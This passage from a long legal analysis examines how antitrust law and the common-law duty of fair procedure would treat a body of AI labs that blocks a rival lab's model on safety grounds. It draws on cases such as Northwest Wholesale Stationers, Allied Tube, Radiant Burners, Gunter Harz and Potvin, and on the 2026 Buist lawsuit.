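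This meant that footnote 17 in *Silver* no longer supported any general duty of procedural fairness. It also meant that a trade association could no longer expect to escape the per se rule by adding an appeals panel, which Ferguson's test had seemed to allow.

The facts made it easy for the Court to be strict about the law. In its last year as a member, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates, roughly an eighth of one percent of its $7.6 million or so in sales. It could still buy from Northwest at the same price. Silver's share-dealing firm, by contrast, had closed. The justices might have hesitated if the cooperative had destroyed Pacific without explanation, though Brennan's reasoning does not depend on the size of the loss.

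### When exclusion is still illegal per se

*Northwest* left the per se rule in place for some boycotts. Brennan found that in the boycotts condemned under it, firms had usually joined to deprive a competitor of something it needed, either by refusing to deal with it themselves or by pressing suppliers or customers to refuse. Often the boycotters dominated the market, and generally they had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott can fall under the per se rule without having all of these features. But a firm expelled from a buying cooperative must at least show that the cooperative has market power or controls something essential to competing. Pacific had not alleged either.

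A year later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court said the per se category was generally limited to firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

For the five labs, much depends on how the body enforces its vote. If the four members control most of the computing power that a frontier model needs and agree to withdraw it from the fifth, the case looks much like *Silver*. If the fifth lab can move to another provider within a couple of weeks, it looks more like *Northwest*. A partial cutoff might also be enough. Brennan said in a footnote that dealing with a competitor on worse terms could justify the per se rule if it put that competitor at a severe disadvantage. A lab that could rent chips only at three times its rivals' price could rely on that remark.

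The law is less clear when the body relies only on the fifth lab's promise to obey, because nobody has then refused to deal with that lab. But the competitors have still agreed on which products one of them may sell, and courts often treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal per se, even without a boycott. The four labs would answer that the veto is ancillary, meaning it supports a larger joint project that benefits customers, such as shared safety testing. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason. That answer would be more convincing if the body did a lot of testing and rarely voted to stop anything.

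### Tribunals and good intentions

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), which Justice Stewart cited in his *Silver* dissent, is the clearest example of a boycott held illegal despite good procedure. Copying a dress design was generally legal, but the Guild's members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. This refusal could harm a shop because the members sold more than 60 percent of the dresses with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more in 1936. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them under threat.

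Besides running trial and appeal tribunals, the Guild gathered proof carefully. It kept a register of original designs, sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and audited its members' books, fining those who sold to banned shops. The Supreme Court still held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had been right to refuse even to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable. The Court counted the tribunals against the Guild because it saw them as part of a private government that made laws for an industry and punished those who broke them, which was a job for Congress.

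A body of AI labs with a rulebook, investigators and an appeals panel would look rather like the Guild, and better procedure would make it look more so. The labs could reply that they are protecting the public, while the Guild was protecting its members' profits. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that reply difficult. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would make buildings and bridges unsafe. The Court did not deny the danger, but said that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

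The Indiana dentists lost on similar grounds. They had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, and argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court would not let them defend an agreement to withhold information by saying that customers would use the information unwisely.

Two other decisions help the labs more. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), the Ninth Circuit upheld a bylaw that excluded players with sight in only one eye. It thought the bylaw's main purpose was to protect the player and others on the ice, and that any effect on competition was trivial. In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), the Supreme Court thought that limits on dentists' advertising might improve competition, because patients find it hard to judge dental work and misleading claims could make it harder.

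The four labs would therefore do best to describe safety in terms of the market, perhaps by saying that customers cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a trusted common test helps careful labs compete. That argument reasonably supports publishing test results or a seal of approval. It gives less support for blocking a model, because customers who knew the results could decide for themselves. The best policy argument for a veto is that the people a dangerous model might hurt are mostly not its customers. This seems right, but it is close to what the engineers said about people who walk under badly built bridges. *Neeld* does not solve this problem, because the absence of one hockey player hardly affects competition, while the absence of one of five frontier models could affect it a great deal.

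### What a hearing can still prove

If the rule of reason applies, a hearing is useful as evidence, but it usually will not help with the plaintiff's first task, which is to show harm to competition and not just to itself. This can be difficult. In *Fourqurean v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2025), a college football player whom the association had refused an extra season persuaded a trial judge to suspend the eligibility rule. The Seventh Circuit reversed because he had not shown harm to competition in a properly defined market. A restrained lab would probably have less trouble, since there are few frontier labs and its rivals would face less pressure to improve while its model stayed off the market. But a two-week delay may be too short to have a measurable effect.

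The lab would not necessarily need a statistical study to prove harm. In 2024 the First Circuit ruled against an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue and rejected the view that only empirical proof of lower output or higher prices can establish harm, according to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*. The trial judge had found that the alliance reduced output and that the airlines could have achieved any competitive benefits in other ways. The First Circuit added that calling an arrangement a joint venture does not change the analysis. The labs could expect the same treatment if they called theirs a safety partnership.

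Procedure matters more once the defendants try to justify the restraint, partly because it bears on motive. Pacific argued that the unreported change of ownership was a pretext, since the members had known about it all along. Brennan replied in a footnote that such a motive "might be more troubling", and that a court should consider it under the rule of reason. A body is easier to believe if it stated its reasons before anyone sued. In the five-lab case, a judge would want to know why the four would not name the test the model had failed. But since *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Court has used intent to help predict a restraint's effects and has refused to let good intentions excuse a harmful restraint.

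A hearing can also narrow the stop. Suppose the fifth lab explains that the worrying capability appears only when the model can run code on its own. The body could then allow the release with that feature switched off. If the body had never asked, the lab could argue at the last step of the rule of reason that a less harmful alternative was available. The Supreme Court said in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) that businesses need not use the least restrictive means, so the four labs would have some leeway. But a body that never considered an alternative will find it hard to show that none would have worked.

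The lack of a hearing is probably not itself a failure to use less restrictive means, though a lab could argue that it is and some judges might agree. A hearing affects how often a body makes mistakes, while the test concerns how much its decision restricts competition. If the four would have imposed the same stop after a hearing, the effect on the market is the same. *Northwest* also makes it unlikely that a court would let the lab use this argument to bring back a duty to hold hearings.

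A hearing has its own antitrust risk. The fifth lab would have to tell four competitors a great deal about an unreleased product, perhaps including its launch date and weaknesses. Competitors who exchange plans of that kind can break the Sherman Act even if they never vote on anything. Plaintiffs would also have access to the transcript, and the restrained lab's lawyers would quote any member who said at the hearing that the new model would take half its customers.

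One federal antitrust statute rewards fair procedure. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a qualifying standards body can limit its liability to actual rather than treble damages by notifying the antitrust agencies of its work, and courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason. To qualify, the body must use procedures that include "openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus". The Act covers testing products against a standard as well as writing one. But it concerns voluntary standards, whereas a veto is binding. It also doesn't reduce the liability of competitors who take part directly and stand to benefit, so the body might pay actual damages while the four labs paid treble damages.

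### The subscribers' lawsuit

Parties other than the restrained lab may also sue. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the essay urged illegal cooperation across the industry, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal AI Slowdown Agreement* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged conduct as a public agreement to slow development collectively. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

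The complaint relies on public evidence, with no leaked documents or inside witnesses. Stan reports that it describes the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating the essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. It also cites Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Sam Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

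Those statements may not be enough. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and executives can all favor slowing down without promising one another to do it. Saying "Dario is right" endorses a view but does not clearly commit the speaker to act on it. OpenAI's confirmation that it was already working with two rivals is more useful to the plaintiffs, though it does not show what the companies agreed to do. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, such as having paid full price for models that improved more slowly than they would have under competition. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, when the case was less than three months old.

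The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They may not need to, because under *Professional Engineers*, sincere concern about safety does not excuse an agreement to restrain competition. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs also say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. That concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may generally lobby the government together without violating the Sherman Act, even if the law they want would hurt their rivals.

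A peer veto would give customers a stronger case than *Buist*, because there would be a written agreement and a record of the vote. A hearing for the restrained lab would make no difference to them. If the body gave the fifth lab ten days' notice and all its evidence, a panel of retired judges heard the case, and the lab accepted the result, the lab would have little to complain about, but its customers would still not get the model. If a million customers could show that the delay cost each of them $5 a month for three months, their losses would be $15 million, trebled to a judgment of $45 million. They could also sue the restrained lab, since it signed the rules under which the others stopped it.

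### The request for an exemption

An antitrust exemption from Congress could protect the labs from both kinds of plaintiff. Four days after Amodei's essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to add one for AI to a defense bill. The *Buist* complaint, filed two days later, pointed out that no exemption existed and no agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

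FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's view in a speech at Georgetown University on 15 September. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would make this worse. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Law360 reported that the administration later dismissed the request.

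The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November gave various reasons for resisting an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law, but admitted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly because developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first. One who preferred agency guidance said guidance is easier to change than a statute, and another asked for prompt replies. At least one respondent would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without it.

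The argument for guidance is good when the labs only want to share test results or agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, because existing law probably allows most of that. The argument is weaker for a veto, because the legal risk comes from the agreement to stop a competitor's product, and guidance cannot remove that risk.

An exemption might also bring back the hearing requirement that *Northwest* rejected. If Congress told the labs to regulate one another but didn't mention antitrust, they would be in much the same position as the New York Stock Exchange in 1963. A court could then refuse immunity to a body that blocked a member without telling the member why. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by writing an express exemption and stating what procedure the labs must follow to keep it.

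## How do courts treat a body that rejects a product as unsafe?

An industry body that judges a product unsafe can refuse it a seal of approval. Its members can go further and agree not to buy, sell or supply anything without the seal. If the maker is a member, the body can also forbid it to sell the product at all. Each step carries more legal risk than the last because it leaves customers with less choice. For example, people who distrust the body can still buy a gas burner without its seal, but the burner is useless to them if the gas companies have agreed not to supply gas to unapproved burners. If the maker may not sell the burner, nobody can buy one, even a customer who has read the test results and disagrees with them.

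A peer veto is a ban on selling, because the four labs stop the release of the fifth lab's model rather than just telling customers that it failed a test. If they enforce the veto by withdrawing computing power, they have also agreed not to deal with the fifth lab. In a footnote to *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court said that joint efforts to enforce a product standard face stricter antitrust scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. But the Court also described any agreement on a standard as implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. An opinion about a product can therefore become a boycott without anyone announcing one, especially when the firms that write the standard also control what a rival needs.

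### Seals that customers can ignore

In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), Judge Wisdom gave industry bodies wide freedom to refuse a seal. Consolidated made sucker rods, steel rods that link together inside an oil well and drive the pump at the bottom. Other makers forged each rod from a single piece of steel, but Consolidated threaded separate heads onto a shaft, which was cheaper. It sold nearly 12 million feet of rods in 1981. That June it applied for the monogram of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the only American body that set standards for oil field equipment. No law required the monogram, but it helped sales.

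API let Consolidated present its design to two subcommittees, one of manufacturers and one of companies that used the rods. The manufacturers left the matter to the users, who thought the rods fell short on tensile strength. API's staff then refused the monogram. After Consolidated threatened to sue, API set up a group to revise the standard and licensed the rods in April 1983, almost two years after the application. Consolidated sued a week later.

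The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the lower court's decision to rule for API without a trial, even though Consolidated had evidence that the delay was unjustified. Judge Wisdom compared the monogram to a good review in *Consumer Reports*. Oil companies were free to buy unapproved rods, so if API tested badly, they would gradually stop trusting its monogram. He also saw no sign of a bad motive, since customers rather than competitors had judged the rods, and API had accepted another new design, with welded heads, at the same time. In his view, a careless or illogical decision about one product was not enough for antitrust liability, because otherwise federal courts would have to review the work of every standards committee.

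Judge Wisdom conceded that a flawed seal of approval does the most harm in the short run, before many buyers have tried unapproved products. This is a bigger problem for AI than for oil rods, because a frontier model could be obsolete before customers learned the body had misjudged it. Still, an industry body of AI labs that only published its verdicts would have a good defense under this decision.

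In *Eliason Corp. v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1977), Judge Joiner paid more attention to who had adopted the standard. Eliason made walk-in coolers and freezers, mostly for food stores. The Foundation, a non-profit, had a hygiene standard for refrigerators in restaurants and similar places. Ten manufacturers and seven public health officials had drafted it, and any manufacturer could take part. But only a council of public health experts could adopt it, and nobody on the council came from industry or stood to gain from the result. The council could approve a draft or send it back, but could not rewrite it. The standard also let manufacturers use other materials that worked equally well.

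Joiner found the standard reasonable in content and procedure, and held that customers' preference for approved products did not make it unlawful. The Sixth Circuit agreed in 1980. But the case is weak authority on rejection because the Foundation never rejected Eliason. The company applied for testing in 1962, changed its mind and got its $1,250 back. Its head objected on principle to private standards. Eliason's yearly sales grew from about $600,000 in 1959 to $2.5 million in 1970.

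Clamp-All Corporation sold couplings for hubless pipe, which has no flared end to receive the next length. It sued the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute and several of its members over their pricing and over what Judge Breyer summarized as improper behavior in connection with quality certification by state and private organizations. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, ruled for the Institute. It reasoned that a joint specification informs makers and buyers more cheaply than separate efforts would. If the specification made it harder for Clamp-All to compete, it did so by providing better information, which antitrust law is meant to encourage. This reasoning does not depend on whether the Institute gave Clamp-All a hearing.

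### A burner without gas

In *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute over a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. Radiant Burners, which made the burner, submitted it twice to the American Gas Association but did not get approval. The Association tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal on those that passed. The firm alleged in its complaint that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests had no objective standards and were influenced by competitors, and that the gas utilities in the Association refused to supply gas for any burner without the seal.

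The lower courts dismissed the case. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, saw no harm to the public because the complaint did not show that people were buying noticeably fewer burners or had lost a better product. The Supreme Court reversed, relying on *Klor's*, its decision about the small appliance shop in San Francisco. It reasoned that Radiant could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if customers could not get gas for them.

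That phrase suggests that the quality of the product is irrelevant, which would make it hard to defend a boycott on safety grounds. But the justices were deciding only whether Radiant could go to trial, so they had to assume that its allegations were true, including the one about biased tests. They heard no evidence that the burner was dangerous. It is therefore uncertain whether they would have condemned the utilities for refusing gas to a burner that had failed an honest test.

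Lawyers have also disagreed about which part of the complaint in *Radiant Burners* mattered. The antitrust scholar Lawrence Sullivan argued that, after that case, even a purely advisory standard is illegal per se if it is unreasonable, because the risk of harm to competitors is too great. Judge Wisdom rejected that view in the sucker rod case. He treated the refusal to supply gas as the decisive fact in *Radiant Burners*, and API had not denied oil companies anything they needed to use Consolidated's rods. His reading fits the Supreme Court's short opinion better, since the Court based its argument on the refusal to supply.

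A frontier model needs computing power about as much as a burner needs gas, so if the four labs' parent companies agree to rent chips only for models the body has approved, the fifth lab can copy much of Radiant's complaint. A cloud company that decided on its own not to host the model would be much safer, because section 1 covers only agreements.

### A packed meeting

*Allied Tube* shows how a safety vote can lead to liability even when the voters follow the rules and partly believe what they say. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, writes the National Electrical Code. Many states and cities adopt the Code as law with little or no change, and many insurers and electrical contractors follow it whether or not it is law. In 1980, when almost all conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel, a company that made plastic conduit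 asked the Association to add it to the Code. There was some scientific reason to worry that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies in the steel industry recruited 230 new members to vote against it and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the merits. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The board rejected an appeal because the steel group had not broken the Association's rules, although it had got around them.

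The jury found that Allied had broken no rule and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still held Allied liable because the company had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded the maker $3.8 million, trebled to $11.4 million, for profits lost because the Code itself deterred buyers. The Association approved plastic conduit in 1984 for buildings under three stories and in 1987 for all buildings.

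On appeal, Allied argued that packing the meeting was lobbying, since governments were so likely to adopt the Code. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that firms may jointly lobby a legislature, but Allied had taken part in the decision itself, in a private body where many members had money at stake. Justice White dissented, arguing that writing a code that states almost always enact is close enough to legislating to deserve the same protection as lobbying a legislature. The majority left the verdict in place without deciding whether packing the meeting broke the Sherman Act.

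Under the decision, the four labs can lobby Congress or a federal agency together for a ban on the fifth lab's model, but they lose their antitrust protection if they impose the ban themselves. Unlike Allied, they would not need to recruit voters, because competitors already hold every vote. Allied's lawyer conceded at oral argument that his client would have had no immunity if the Association's rules had given steel makers a veto over changes to the Code.

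Justice Brennan wrote the *Allied Tube* opinion three years after writing in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that antitrust law does not itself require fair process. The two opinions can be reconciled because the expelled shop in *Northwest* wanted a hearing for its own sake, while the Court in *Allied Tube* cared about safeguards because they determine whether a standard benefits customers. Brennan wrote that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and when the procedure keeps members with an interest in suppressing a product from biasing the result. A body whose members vote down a rival's product has trouble meeting those conditions, even if it gives ample notice.

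### The spaghetti racket

A case about tennis rackets is more encouraging for a body that wants to ban a product. In the early 1970s Werner Fischer, a Bavarian horticulturist, made what became known as the spaghetti racket, which had two layers of main strings, one on each side of the cross strings. He did not weave the main strings through the cross strings, so they slid sideways when they hit the ball, held it longer and gave it heavy topspin. According to Sports Illustrated's *A Weighty Matter of Spaghetti and Tennis Balls* (1978), the International Tennis Federation had not defined a racket in its 65 years, so a player could have used even a broom at Wimbledon without breaking its rules.

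In September 1977, lower-ranked players with the new racket beat several leading professionals. Other professionals went on strike or threatened to boycott the French championships. At the start of October, the Federation's management committee watched a demonstration match in Barcelona, read reports from national associations and imposed a temporary ban. The United States Tennis Association, which sanctions official tournaments in America, adopted the ban about two weeks later. In July 1978, the Federation's members replaced the temporary ban with a permanent rule requiring strings to be interlaced or bonded where they cross.

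Gunter Harz, who had worked for Fischer, ran a company in Omaha that sold a modified version called Play Spaghetti. He sued the American association for treble damages. Judge Schatz heard the case, *Gunter Harz Sports v. US Tennis Ass'n* (1981), without a jury. He declined to apply the per se rule because the association neither made nor sold rackets and had no agreement with anyone who did. But he did not let the association blame the Federation for the ban, since the association had chosen to belong to the Federation and follow its rules.

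Schatz then applied the test that *Denver Rockets* and later cases had drawn from *Silver*. By then the test had four parts, requiring that a ban have a legitimate purpose, be reasonably related to that purpose, restrict no more than necessary, and be imposed through adequate procedure.

Judge Schatz thought the purpose was legitimate. The tennis bodies wanted to preserve the character of the game and hold orderly tournaments, and nothing suggested that they meant to hurt a manufacturer. Harz complained that nobody had written down what the "character of the game" was. Schatz replied that everyone understood it to mean the way people had played tennis for many years, and that the officials had been worried specifically about topspin.

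Schatz deferred heavily to the officials on whether the ban was related to its purpose. He said it did not matter whether he would have reached the same decision, as long as they had an objective basis for theirs. A German university study had concluded that the racket should stay legal, but it had also found that players would hit almost nothing except heavy spin, which he thought supported the officials' concern. An Italian laboratory measured 17 percent more spin than an ordinary racket produced, and an American study of Play Spaghetti found 20 to 60 percent more. The coach Vic Braden, who had directed the American study, testified that a good lob could force an opponent to climb nine feet up the back fence.

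Schatz also found the ban no broader than necessary. Harz's side had wanted a two-year trial, but players were already walking out of tournaments. The chairman of the American association's equipment committee had suggested separate "open racket" tournaments, but the association rejected the idea because it would have complicated its rankings. The temporary ban let national associations apply to experiment with the racket in clubs, and the permanent rule let the Federation approve an unusual racket that did not add significant spin.

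Harz's main complaint was about procedure. In March 1978 he had asked to speak to the management committee, and the Federation's staff told his wife by telephone that the committee's meetings were closed to outsiders. More than a year later, he asked the American association for a hearing and a chance to demonstrate the racket, and it referred him to the Federation. Schatz admitted that neither body was a model of due process but held that they had done enough. The Federation had explained its worries publicly, asked Fischer for sample rackets, and sent a draft of the rule to manufacturers around the world for comment. It revised the draft, partly because manufacturers pointed out that the wording would outlaw many ordinary rackets.

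Schatz thought written comments were enough because the Federation was making a general rule. The rule covered every double-strung racket and several other designs, and a hearing for everyone it affected might have stopped the Federation from acting at all. Harz could also have used the approval procedure. A maker could submit a prototype with test data, receive preliminary findings and answer them in writing. A member of the technical committee testified that a maker could also appeal in person. The maker had to pay for the tests and prove its case. Harz had never submitted Play Spaghetti, although he said it produced less spin than Fischer's racket.

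In *Gunter Harz Sports Inc v. United States Tennis Association Inc* (1981), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the decision and emphasized the approval procedure. They refused to exempt tennis from antitrust law because the association had "enormous economic clout" through its control of a major sport. They did not decide what would happen if officials applied the rule arbitrarily.

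The four labs would like a judge to defer to them as Schatz deferred to the tennis officials. Under his approach, a single ambiguous test might be enough to justify a stop. But the tennis officials, unlike the labs, did not sell the kind of product they were judging. Tennis also needs common equipment rules for matches to be fair, whereas two labs can sell quite different models. And even under the ban, Harz could still sell his racket to anyone who played outside sanctioned events.

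His reason for denying Harz a hearing would help the labs if they adopted a general rule, such as a limit on how much a released model may help someone build a weapon. They could publish a draft, invite comments and apply the final rule to everyone, including themselves. The reason does not fit a Thursday vote on one lab's model, because a body that decides whether a particular product passed a test is judging one firm, and only that firm may be able to explain the result.

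### The four-part test after 1985

*Northwest* probably ended the procedural part of this test as a separate requirement. That part came from *Silver*, which depended on the securities laws, and tennis officials had no statutory mandate to regulate rackets. Judge Wisdom drew the same conclusion about API. Consolidated had listed defects in API's procedure, including the lack of any appeal, but he called the list irrelevant because Congress had not sanctioned API as a self-regulating monopoly.

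A restrained lab could still argue that *Gunter Harz* applies in part. The Ninth Circuit in *Northwest* required a hearing to avoid the per se rule, but Schatz chose the rule of reason on other grounds and treated procedure as one sign of whether the ban was reasonable. He also found the procedure adequate, so he did not have to decide whether a ban that passed the other three parts of the test would fail for inadequate procedure. *Allied Tube* gives the lab some support because it connects the value of a safety standard to how a body adopts it.

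The argument probably allows the lab to use bad procedure only as evidence. The Supreme Court wrote in *Northwest* that the absence of procedural safeguards "can in no sense determine the antitrust analysis", which leaves little room for a test that a body can fail on procedure alone.

The rest of the test is also out of date. Schatz considered the tennis bodies' reasons almost immediately, but under *American Express*, the plaintiff must first prove harm to competition. Harz might fail to do so today, because buyers had plenty of other rackets. If a frontier lab proved such harm, the four would need to show a benefit to competition, which is harder than showing an objective basis for their concern.

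### What standards bodies mean by due process

Bodies that write technical standards use "due process" to mean their own working rules, not the constitutional guarantee. The best-known American rules come from two sources. OMB Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy, governs when federal agencies use private standards instead of writing their own. The Essential Requirements of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization, set out what the standards bodies it accredits must do.

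The Circular lists five attributes of a proper standards body: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Openness means anyone with an interest can take part, and balance means no single interest dominates. Since its 2016 revision, the Circular has described due process as published procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to study drafts and prepare objections, access to other participants' objections, and an impartial way to resolve conflicts. Consensus requires general agreement but not unanimity, and the body must consider objections fairly.

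ANSI's version gives everyone with a direct and material interest the right to state a position and the reasons for it, to have the body consider it, and to appeal. It is more specific about balance, and the usual test for a safety standard is that no one category of interest should hold more than a third of the seats on the voting committee. Five labs with one seat each would therefore need at least ten other members, such as customers, academic researchers and public officials.

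The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which can spare a qualifying body treble damages, takes its definition of such a body from the 1998 version of the Circular. That version listed due process without explaining it. Congress partly explained it in the Act's findings, which describe notice to everyone known to be affected, a chance to participate, access to essential information about drafts, and a right to appeal an adverse decision.

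These rules mainly govern how a body writes a standard, so they are less useful to a firm whose product the body is judging. A lab that receives notice of a draft learns what the limit will be, but not why the body thinks its model exceeds it. A right to comment before the vote on the standard doesn't help two years later in a dispute over whether somebody ran the test correctly. An ANSI-style appeal may also be limited to whether the standards committee followed its own procedures.

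In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule that would have required all product certifiers to give buyers certain information along with a seal or listing, according to NIST, the federal standards institute. The rule would have put further duties on certifiers whose approval others relied on. In 1980 Congress took away the Commission's power to issue such a rule.

An international standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065, comes closer to what a blocked lab would want. A certifier that follows it must tell an applicant why it refused certification. The people who tested the product may not make the final decision, and people who had no part in that decision must resolve any appeal. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accreditor requires it. It is designed for refusals that leave a firm without a certificate, not for competitors who can keep the product off the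 market.

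## When do state law and contract require fair procedure?

The common-law duty of fair procedure developed mostly in cases about doctors and dentists. A lab would have to persuade a court that the duty also protects a large company when one of its products is blocked. If the court disagreed, the lab could still rely on the industry body's own rules.

### A surgeon and an orthodontist

Italo Falcone, a surgeon and obstetrician in New Jersey, had degrees from a college of osteopathy in Philadelphia and from the University of Milan's medical school. He also had an unrestricted state license to practice medicine and surgery. In 1956 the Middlesex County Medical Society refused him full membership under an unwritten rule that members must have spent four years at a medical college approved by the American Medical Association. The Association did not approve the Philadelphia college, and Falcone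 had spent only seven months in Milan. Two local hospitals dropped him because they accepted only doctors who belonged to the Society.

In *Falcone v. Middlesex Co. Medical Soc.* (1961), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a county medical society to admit Dr. Falcone. Courts had traditionally let social clubs, churches and lodges choose their own members. The justices thought the medical society was different because its virtual monopoly over the use of local hospitals let it keep a licensed surgeon from working and keep patients from choosing him. They called its power over membership "fiduciary", meaning that the society had to use it reasonably and for the benefit of the profession and the public. They compared this obligation to the old duty of innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers, which one scholar traced to the local monopolies those trades once had.

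The court objected mainly to the unwritten rule used against Falcone, which as applied to him had nothing to do with medical standards. The state medical society had heard his appeal, though without letting him bring a lawyer. The Society did not own the hospitals, and its decision threatened his practice only because the hospitals followed it. His situation resembles that of a lab whose rivals enforce a veto through computing power.

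Leon Pinsker could legally practice orthodontics in California without joining the orthodontists' societies, and he earned a good living at it. The societies rejected him twice without officially giving a reason. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Soc. of Orthodontists* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that he could still challenge the rejection because membership was a "practical necessity" for an orthodontist who wanted a good living and full recognition in the field.

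By the time the case came back five years later, the societies had explained that they thought Pinsker was sharing patients with a partner who lacked the training they required. Pinsker said he had stopped doing so months before the final decision, but the local society had never asked him. Its only new evidence was an official's conversation with two orthodontists "while waiting for lunch" on the day of the decision. They told him only that at least one of Pinsker's colleagues was still in the office.

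In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the court held that when the law forbids a private association to act arbitrarily, its decision must be both rational and procedurally fair. The orthodontic societies had to tell Pinsker why they proposed to reject him and give him a fair chance to answer. But the court upheld their rule against sharing patients, saying that judges should refuse to enforce a society's rule only if it is contrary to public policy or patently unreasonable. A rule against releasing models that help people make weapons would easily meet that standard.

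The societies argued that Pinsker's full hearing at trial made up for their failure to give him one. The court disagreed because a trial judge had neither the societies' expertise nor their discretion. They also seemed to argue that he had given up his right to a hearing by never asking for one, but the court replied that their bylaws gave him no right to one. On this point, a blocked lab may be better off under California law than under *Silver*, which made the right depend on a timely request.

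The court also warned in a footnote that rejecting someone under an ambiguous rule without first explaining the rule's meaning could be arbitrary. The four labs could face that objection if they banned "unsafe" models in their rules without stating how the body would measure safety.

### How much power, and how much procedure?

California's current test comes from a dispute between Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, and the insurer MetLife. MetLife put him on its lists of preferred doctors in 1990, under a contract that either side could end "with or without cause" on thirty days' notice. It removed him in 1992. When he pressed for an explanation, MetLife said that his malpractice history did not meet its standard, which excluded doctors with more than two malpractice suits. Patients had sued Potvin four times, abandoning three of the suits and settling the fourth for $713,000. He said that other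 insurers dropped him too and that he lost most of his patients.

In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an insurer owes fair procedure only if it is so powerful that removal from its list of physicians significantly impairs "the ability of an ordinary, competent physician" to practice in a particular area. The test is objective, so Potvin's own loss of income was relevant but not decisive. The court sent the case back so that he could try to prove MetLife had that much power.

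MetLife also argued that Potvin had given up any right to a hearing by agreeing to the clause allowing termination without cause. The majority refused to enforce the clause to the extent that it took away a right to fair procedure that he otherwise had. This could help a lab whose industry body may stop a release "in its sole discretion", because under *Potvin* those words would not by themselves defeat a common-law claim to reasons and a chance to reply.

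Justice Janice Rogers Brown dissented. She pointed out that bills to give doctors similar rights had failed in the legislature, and asked why doctors should get a hearing when companies could lay off textile workers and bank employees without one. She also thought the test was too vague for an insurer with a significant market share to predict which doctors were entitled to hearings, so the insurer would have to hold them for everyone or give up its standards. Her objection would be stronger if the plaintiff were a large AI company.

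The California Supreme Court has since made the duty easier to satisfy. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the University of Southern California, a private university, had expelled a student for violence against a former girlfriend. Although the university did not control entry to any profession, the justices required fair procedure because education is a quasi-public service and a student expelled on such a charge may find it hard to finish a degree elsewhere. But they held that he had no right to a live hearing where he could question the witnesses.

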